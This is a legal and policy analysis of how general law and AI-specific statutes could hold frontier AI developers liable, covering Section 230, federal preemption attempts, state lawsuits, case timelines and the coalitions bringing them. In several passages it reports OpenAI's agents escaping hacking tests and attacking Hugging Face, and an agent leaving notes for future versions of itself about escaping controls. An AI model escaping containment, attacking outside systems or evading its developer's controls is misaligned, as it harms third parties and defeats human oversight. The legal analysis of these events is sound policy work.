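Section 230 protects online services from liability for information provided by "another" information content provider. This is a problem for AI developers because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as one of its providers, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI developers. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content". Senator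 Josh Hawley tried to write that exclusion into the statute in 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill.

Developers can reply that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. The Daily Journal cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human speech also rearranges words people have encountered before. If remixing were enough for immunity, newspapers could claim it too. The developers' argument is stronger when a chatbot copies a web page word for word, because someone else wrote the text.

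Using both defenses together is risky. A developer has the strongest First Amendment protection if it argues that the output expresses its own choices, but to get Section 230 immunity it has to argue that someone else provided the output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns that a platform can lose both protections. This may be why OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 against Walters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company had little reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win on defamation law.

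### How courts have applied Section 230

Section 230 protection can depend on who created the content, as two rulings on March 24, 2026, show. In both cases, victims of a stock fraud sued Meta over scam advertisements on its platforms. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements and made some of the images. Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect "that degree of participation". The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* said that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed their case because the scammers alone had created the fraud.

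The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter criticize the *Bouck* ruling, arguing that an AI tool is neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. That reasoning holds for a font menu, but a tool that adds its own promises to an advertisement does more than display the customer's message.

Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it could not have known about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) criticizes Seeborg for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. LASST faces the same difficulty in its hacking case against OpenAI, because it must prove that the company acted knowingly. *Bouck* is a helpful comparison for LASST, but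 a weak precedent for a state criminal statute.

Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* suit in June, under a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over misstatements in securities sales. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the false statements, and that argument turned their suit into a securities case. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Plaintiffs in other AI cases could make the same mistake by describing a claim in a way that defeats one federal defense but triggers another.

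Courts have also become less willing to apply Section 230 to claims about product design. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly keep children hooked, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses its Section 230 argument early will therefore usually have to go through discovery before it can appeal. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, objects that Section 230 was mainly meant to end bad cases before they became expensive.

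No court seems to have applied Section 230 to a chatbot accused of contributing to a death. The question may come up in a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Her lawyers argue that ChatGPT actively communicates with users and is not a "passive repository" for other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. In October 2026 she also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims. No ruling on either defense appears to be public.

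### The federal attempts to block state AI laws

The broadest defense would be a federal statute that stopped states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law", but only if the law treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions.

A Senate compromise in June would have shortened the ban to five years and tied it to federal funding. The compromise expressly protected general law, including consumer statutes and common law (rules that judges develop case by case), as long as the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

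The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes the moratorium proposals as covering only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. The exceptions voted on in 2025 were narrower than that description implies. Under the House version, a judge would have had to compare a frontier model with a similar non-AI system, which may not exist. Under the Senate compromise, OpenAI could have argued that an order to redesign its tests was a disproportionate burden, even if the order was based on an old law.

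It is also unclear whether the House ban would have blocked injury suits. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations did not block common-law injury suits. In 2008 it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did. The House text banned enforcement of any "law or regulation", the same phrase the boat statute used. Plaintiffs could have cited that wording, but defendants could have cited the exceptions, which mentioned civil liability.

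Supporters of preemption tried again that fall through a provision in the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, and Congress passed the bill without the provision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) separately asked whether state AI laws might obstruct telecommunications services. The states answered that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's office, 2025).

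In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing other agencies to look for ways to discourage such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute forbids the law. That would be very hard to show for nuisance law or an ordinary ban on deception.

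The White House's 2026 framework would spare "laws of general applicability" from preemption, but it also recommends that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. This recommendation could threaten the Tumbler Ridge suits, even though they rely on ordinary negligence law.

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group said the plan did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

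The word "targeting" could have limited which laws were suspended. SB 53 would almost certainly have been suspended because it targets AI development. California could have argued that its suit against OpenAI was unaffected, since public nuisance law doesn't target any technology.

| Proposal | Wording on general law | Suit over a false safety claim | Court order on testing unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
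| House ban, May 2025 | Must treat AI "in the same manner" as comparable systems | Probably survives | Doubtful |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | No "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | Probably survives | Depends on the burden |
| White House framework, 2026 | Keeps "laws of general applicability", bars regulating development | Survives | Doubtful |
| House draft, June 2026 | Bars laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Survives | Probably survives |

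*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious September draft by Senate negotiators, which would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block dangerous models, and overridden state AI laws. Such a federal system could weaken general law even if the statute expressly preserved it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued over a car that had no airbag. The federal safety statute preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked the suit because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. A developer whose model had passed a federal review might argue that a state court could not demand more.

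### What is in force in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. No federal statute broadly bars states from regulating AI development or applying general law to it, although narrower statutes can block particular claims, as in *Bouck*. The executive order remains in effect, the White House framework is only a recommendation, and Section 230 still has no AI exception.

States have continued to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October used the same lawyers and much of the same text but filed separately. One advantage of separate suits is that a loss in one state would not end the other cases.

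The politics of preemption have changed too. Trahan revised her proposal, and none of the three leading frontier AI bills, including hers, would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Smith expected state laws to keep differing but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

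### The case for technology-neutral law

Some opponents of AI-specific statutes think general law is better than such statutes, not just a substitute until Congress acts. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new inventions repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies help write the rules, and agencies are slow to update them. General rules avoid much of this because they address a harm whatever technology causes it. Dickinson wants legal changes in response to technology to be "rare, modest, and general".

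Daniel Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research group, adds a fairness argument in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025). He points out that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. A special rule for algorithms could push employers back to relying on supervisors. It would also favor large companies, which can afford audits that start-ups cannot.

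General law can also cover dangerous models that fall outside a statute defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Negligence law, for example, has no computing threshold, so a developer can't escape it by training a model more efficiently. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, warn that technical measures like training compute are often poor proxies for harm, and recommend regulating how people use AI and what effects it has.

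Critics reply that courts are badly placed to write safety rules. Few judges have technical training, and they see only the disputes that someone can afford to bring. The Raine family is still waiting for a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, and that ruling may bind only the parties. A legislature can hold hearings, hire experts and set one rule for every developer before anyone is hurt.

Defenders of general law can answer that judges already decide cases about drugs and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses, and that courts, though slow, rule on real facts. A higher court or another state can reject a judge's mistaken reasoning, whereas a mistaken federal rule applies everywhere until Congress or an agency changes it.

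The critics' best argument is that some dangers fit no existing legal category. Suppose Pellworth trains a model that it doesn't know how to contain, but it tells its investors the truth, promises its customers nothing, and has never had a model escape. Most doctrines that could reach an ordinary company would give a court little to act on until something went wrong. Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate uses, which doesn't help much here because nobody is using the model yet. They also think general-purpose AI needs some new regulatory tools.

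Lyons argues that if AI reveals that the law protects people poorly, legislators should fix the law for everyone. They could, for instance, require independent review of any private activity that might kill thousands of people. But that statute would apply to very few industries, and legislators would need to decide what counts as a review of an AI model, so they would have written most of an AI law without calling it one.

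Cato acknowledges that general law can restrict too much as well as too little. It suggests temporary exemptions, called regulatory sandboxes, for companies testing products that old rules fit badly. It also wants Congress to clarify that a state may update a general statute to cover AI without turning it into an AI law. Lyons praises Utah for providing that the use of AI is no defense to a consumer claim, and California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI is similar. Both provisions are specific to AI, but they help courts apply general law.

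Lawsuits can also show legislators where a statute is needed. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), another AEI article, describes Florida's case as both a model for other plaintiffs and a list of problems lawmakers might address, whether or not the state wins.

Computer crime is a good test of the argument for neutral law. Before legislatures passed hacking statutes, prosecutors had to charge break-ins under theft and trespass laws, which were much better suited to physical property. Dickinson uses the federal hacking statute as a case study in the problems of technology-specific law, and courts have struggled for decades over what "authorization" means in it. But LASST's case against OpenAI would be much weaker without California's hacking statute, which legislators wrote for computers long before AI agents that break into other companies' systems were a concern.

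## Reach and speed compared

The choice between general law and AI-specific law depends partly on how early in a model's development each can reach, and how soon it can do so. The table compares the general doctrines by reach.

| Law | Developers covered | Stages it can affect | Must harm come first? | Strongest order available | Has a court made such an order over a frontier developer's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
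| Charity law | Those with charitable property, mainly OpenAI | All, through the nonprofit's board | No | Blocking or undoing a restructuring | None reported; a judge refused Musk an injunction in 2025 |
| Directors' duties | Every corporation | All, through the company's board | Usually, as a loss to the company | Damages that directors pay to the company | None reported |
| Securities law | Any that sell shares | What investors hear about any stage | For investors, yes; for the SEC, no | A halt to share sales, or damages | None reported |
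| Consumer law | Any that sell to the public | Release and use, plus any testing the company advertises | Not for an attorney general | An injunction with civil penalties | None reported; Florida's request is pending |
| Product liability | Any that distribute a model | Release and use, including design choices made in training | Yes | Damages, sometimes punitive | None reported |
| Negligence | All | All | Yes | Damages, sometimes punitive | None reported |
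| Public nuisance | All | Internal testing, release and use, and possibly training | No, if harm is likely enough | An order to change or stop the dangerous activity | None reported; California's suit is pending |
| Computer-access law | Any whose systems enter other people's computers | Internal testing and use | Yes, a break-in | An injunction, and damages for the computers' owner | None reported; LASST's suit is pending |

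No court seems to have used any of these laws to make a frontier developer delay a release, change its testing or stop training a model. The closest case is the April 2026 order that kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked, which affected one user.

Charity law can affect every stage of development, but hardly any developer except OpenAI holds charitable property. Negligence law covers every developer and every stage, but it applies only after someone has been hurt. Public nuisance is the only doctrine in the table that covers every developer, can directly govern internal tests and doesn't require an injury. So California's suit over the Hugging Face attack will probably show more about the reach of general law than any other pending case.

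### How long the cases have taken

These times run to December 5, 2026.

| Case | Event to filing | Filing to first important ruling | Filing to judgment or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | 5 years 5 months after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm | 7 months | 21 months (verdict for OpenAI) |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 8 months after her son's death | 7 months | 15 months (settlement) |
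| Raine v. OpenAI | 4 months after their son's death | None on the main claims after 15 months | Pending |
| Florida v. OpenAI | About 2 years after GPT-4o's release | 3 months (on which court should hear the case) | Pending |
| LASST v. OpenAI | 12 weeks after the Hugging Face attack began | None after 2 months | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | 18 weeks after the attack began | None after 3 weeks | Pending |

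Musk and Garcia each waited seven months for a first important ruling, while the attack on Hugging Face began three days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, 2026. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but someone has to ask for it. Faster courts would not have prevented the attack, because the public knew nothing about the earlier escapes.

Lawyers moved quickly once OpenAI had disclosed the attack. Their pace may be fast enough for a danger that grows through repeated incidents, because a court order in 2027 could still govern the tests of later models. But an appeal can add a year or more.

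### Tobacco, opioids and lead paint

The largest American cases over dangers to public health took much longer. By 1950, good studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Smokers began suing in 1954 and for four decades collected almost nothing. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In November 1998, the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

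Even a win can take years to have an effect. The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999 and won in 2006. The judge ordered them to publish statements correcting their lies about smoking, but appeals and arguments over the wording kept the statements out of newspapers until 2017 and out of shops until 2023.

Purdue Pharma began selling the opioid OxyContin in 1996. West Virginia sued in 2001 and settled three years later for $10 million, which did little to slow sales. Cities, counties and states began filing many more suits in 2014. Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion. A judge approved Purdue's bankruptcy settlement in November 2025, 29 years after OxyContin went on sale. The California lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement.

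AI cases could go faster. Tobacco plaintiffs had to link a cancer to decades of smoking, whereas a developer may have logs of which agent entered which computer and when. Public enforcers also sued much sooner this time, within months of the attack. The tobacco and opioid settlements did some good even though they came late, because people were still smoking and taking the drugs, but 19 years after an AI catastrophe there might be nobody left for a settlement to protect.

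### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

General law can work quickly and cost a developer a lot when a statute sets the damages. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books. Under the Copyright Act, which applies to everyone, a copyright owner can recover $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without having to prove any loss.

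In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books was fair use, which is lawful without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In July he let the authors suing Anthropic represent other copyright owners too. Anthropic settled within weeks, about a year after they sued, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. Statutory damages for the same books could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. The upper figure was more than five times what Anthropic had just raised from investors, so the company had a strong reason to settle before the trial set for December.

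The settlement shows the potential cost of general law better than its reach. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete any model, and Alsup's ruling left it free to train on books it had bought. No statute sets similar damages for each computer that an escaped model enters. Under California's hacking statute, the owner has to prove what the break-in cost.

### What changed before any judgment

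Pressure from officials has changed frontier developers' conduct more than court judgments have. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control seven months after Delaware's attorney general began her review, and accepted binding conditions about five months later. The attorneys general could get these terms without a trial because OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. They won't have that leverage again until the company wants something else from them.

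A subpoena is quick to send, but the response may be slow or incomplete. California announced its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served its subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Dissatisfied with OpenAI's response, the state sued 48 days after serving the subpoena.

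Fear of being sued can work faster than any of this, and may explain why OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued. California was already investigating when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, and the investigation may have contributed to that decision. Florida requested an injunction on September 28, and LASST's suit and the state's subpoena followed the next day. These actions did not visibly prolong the pause, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1.

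### What AI statutes require

Three statutes offer the best comparison for general law. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including for models they use only internally. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

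SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

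New York's RAISE Act is similar but stricter in some ways. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The largest developers must register and help pay for a new oversight office. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

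The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market, and neither California nor New York gave its officials a comparable power. But the European rules apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover one that a company is still testing in California.

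SB 53 can miss such a model too. The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident, although OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked another company. Most of the statute's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An enforcer could argue that the agents did this, but OpenAI could dispute it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually caused harm and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

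### How long the statutes took

| Statute | First proposed | Became law | Main duties begin | Penalties can begin | Proposal to penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| California SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |

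None of these was faster than Musk's 21 months from filing to verdict. Each also met political obstacles that a lawsuit does not face. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the first version of SB 53, in 2024 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act six months after it passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and then had it amended. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

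A statute has a large advantage in speed because it binds every covered company from the day it takes effect, while a verdict against OpenAI would not bind Google. States can also copy one another's statutes. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that closely follows California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

There appears to be no public record of a penalty against a frontier developer under any of these statutes. New York couldn't have imposed one yet, and the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months. California had been able to seek penalties for eleven months, but in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) still described the state as making basic choices about how to carry out SB 53, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed their safety plans should be. So far,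 AI-specific law has no better record of enforcement against frontier developers than general law.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

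The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or how much AI research a company automates. A judge would have no obvious basis in general law for imposing limits like these.

The government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months, which is longer than Garcia's whole case took. Hashim and colleagues mention no such delay in the other two bills, though a licensing system like Schiff's would need trained staff and working tests before it could approve anything.

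All three are also a long way from becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires and must be reintroduced. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A narrower proposal from July would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*).

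Some legislators want more lawsuits as well as more regulation. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Using an AI statute in a general lawsuit

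General law and AI-specific law can fill gaps in each other. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, but its only remedy for breaking a plan is a penalty. California's Unfair Competition Law creates few duties of its own, but it allows injunctions against business practices that break other laws. If a large developer had promised in its plan to isolate its hacking tests and was about to run one on an open network, the attorney general could argue that this was an unlawful practice and ask a court, before the test began, to order the developer to follow its plan.

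It is less clear whether a private plaintiff could do the same, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general collect its penalties. A developer would argue that legislators meant to bar suits by anyone else. The plaintiff could cite SB 53's provision that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) would also help the plaintiff. In that case, the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the statute itself. The plaintiff would still need to have lost money or property.

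This combination could also reach companies that SB 53 does not penalize. Suppose Pellworth trained its model with enough computing power to qualify as a frontier developer, but its only customers are 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. Its revenue is $24 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold for a large developer. SB 53 still forbids it to lie about catastrophic risk, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A state suit for unfair competition could penalize Pellworth anyway. For a company above the threshold, SB 53 adds a larger penalty. One false web page, counted as one violation, could cost $1 million under SB 53 but only $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law.

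An injured person could use a breach of SB 53 to help prove negligence. California courts presume that someone was careless if they broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. If a developer ignored its own containment rules and an escaped model shut down a hospital, a patient would have a good argument that the presumption applies. If the developer's only breach was filing its incident report three days late, the patient would probably have to show that a prompt report would have kept the hospital running. A jury can count compliance with a statute in a company's favor, but compliance doesn't prove that the company was careful.

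Published safety plans help even when nobody has broken a statute, because courts can use them as a standard for comparison. If four developers isolate their hacking tests and a fifth does not, a jury can reasonably ask why. The plans also make precise injunctions easier to write. If a judge found Florida's phrase "third-party approved" too vague, the judge could borrow a more exact standard from a plan that a developer had already shown it could follow.

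Developers could respond by writing vaguer plans, as they can under deception law, because SB 53 specifies which subjects a plan must cover but mostly lets developers set the standards. However, a large developer that weakened its plan would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days. If a model later escaped from a test that the old plan would have required the company to isolate, the victim's lawyer could show the jury both versions and the company's reason for the change.

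## Who joins and who opposes each kind of case

Most people who have used general law against AI developers had aims other than slowing AI down. Parents suing over chatbots want compensation and safer products, and community foundations wanted OpenAI's charitable wealth kept for charity. Groups that worry mainly about catastrophe, such as LASST, are small and often have doubtful standing to sue, so they need allies whose aims differ from theirs.

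### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law drew the most varied coalition, because people who cared about the money and those who cared about safety could object to the same transaction. Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, in a case he later dropped. Public Citizen, an early objector, cited his evidence when it urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. It argued in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* that a nonprofit that no longer served its purpose should dissolve and give its assets, probably worth billions, to other charities.

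In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI and put its charitable assets under independent control. The state had done something similar in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross became a for-profit company and two new foundations received about $3 billion.

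Twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's case the same month, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit staff. Soon afterwards, in the Not For Private Gain letter, more than 30 people asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. The signers included several former employees and three Nobel laureates, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In August more than 100 people signed another open letter, organized by the watchdog group the Midas Project. Among other questions, they asked OpenAI whether it would still have a legal duty to put its mission before profit.

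These groups wanted partly incompatible things. A high enough price might have satisfied those that wanted charitable money, but not people who wanted the nonprofit to keep control, because a foundation with billions of dollars and no votes can't stop a dangerous release. The October 2025 deal gave the nonprofit both a large stake and formal control. But the stake also means that the foundation and any charities it funds get richer as OpenAI grows. In July 2025, three months after nonprofits and community groups petitioned against OpenAI, the company had announced a $50 million fund for such organizations.

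### Families, investors and their lawyers

Product liability cases attract bereaved families and lawyers who have sued technology companies before. The Tech Justice Law Project filed the seven suits of November 2025 together with the Social Media Victims Law Center. States hire such lawyers too. In January 2026, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in the first state suit over chatbot harm (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). His outside law firm had a leading part in the opioid and social media cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

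Some lawyers work on both kinds of danger. Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general, represents the nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development and has also sued OpenAI for a private client over psychological harm. Most plaintiffs in such cases, like Florida, complain that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. People worried about catastrophe would want the same testing documents as these plaintiffs.

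Investors have mostly stayed out of these cases. The most likely plaintiffs in a case against a company's directors are pension funds, such as the New York and Colorado funds that led the Boeing suit. These funds can hold shares for decades and may value better safety oversight, but they also want the company's value to rise, so they would have little reason to support an order that stopped the company from building its next model.

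### The fifteen-state letter

On August 3, 2026, just over three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of evidence and warned that a court could punish it for losing any (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). One category was notes that an agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Another was concerns and recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. These may matter more in court than the notes, because a rejected recommendation would help prove that the company knew about the danger.

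The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run such tests safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop, but Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later, and six of the other signers sued in October. Florida, also a signer, had sued in June.

All fifteen signers were Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Actions about children and privacy have had much broader support.

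| Action | Attorneys general | Party | Main subject |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Letter to AI companies, August 2025 | 44 | Both | Sexual conversations with children |
| Investigation of OpenAI, June 2026 | 42 | Both | User safety, data and children |
| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | 15 | All Republican | The Hugging Face attack |
| Suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | 8 | 7 Republicans, 1 Democrat | False safety claims and harm to users |
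| California's suit, November 2026 | 1 | Democrat | The Hugging Face attack |
| Oregon's suit, November 2026 | 1 | Democrat | Child safety |
| Filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy, November 2026 | 42 | Almost evenly split | Sale of users' chats |

Including Florida, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI by early December, eight of them through Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the October group was far smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. More lawsuits may follow from the June investigation, which New York leads. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that the investigation became public days after OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares.

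The table does not prove that Democrats care less about escaped models. Bonta brought the most ambitious state case about the attack, and it isn't publicly known whether Bird invited Democrats to sign. Joining a bankruptcy filing also costs much less than starting a lawsuit. The Illinois Attorney General lists ten of the August signers in the Character.AI coalition, alongside California and New York, so the two parties can evidently still work together against an AI company.

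They describe the attack differently, though. Bird said that "the AI weaponized itself" (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The California Attorney General blames OpenAI's own decisions. The accounts are compatible, since a model can do something alarming because people tested it carelessly. But OpenAI's lawyers could quote Bird to suggest that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

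### What the allies want

Many of these officials want American AI companies to win. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about sexual conversations between chatbots and children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). They threatened the companies with consequences for knowingly harming children, but also wrote, "We wish you success in the race for AI dominance" (passage published by the Louisiana Attorney General). When Alabama's Steve Marshall announced his subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, he said states should also foster innovation and protect America's competitiveness (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). An official with those views could support sealing off a dangerous test but would probably oppose a freeze on training.

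Consumer law also offers attorneys general large sums and a popular cause. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million. The states suing OpenAI are following that model. An attorney general who is running for office can explain such a verdict to voters much more easily than a new rule on containing AI models during testing.

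Private lawyers who work for a share of the recovery have a reason to settle, because a settlement pays them whether or not the defendant changes its practices. Even a lawyer who wants a precedent must let the client decide whether to accept an offer. Megan Garcia, for example, was entitled to settle even though that ended the chance of a binding ruling in her case.

The tobacco litigation is the clearest warning of the financial interests these cases can create. Arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Florida, Texas and Mississippi. Under the 1998 settlement, payments to states depended partly on how many cigarettes the companies sold. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company said this might bankrupt it, and more than 30 states supported its request for a smaller bond because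 they were relying on its payments. States that accepted yearly payments from an AI developer could come to depend on its growth in the same way.

### Musk as an ally

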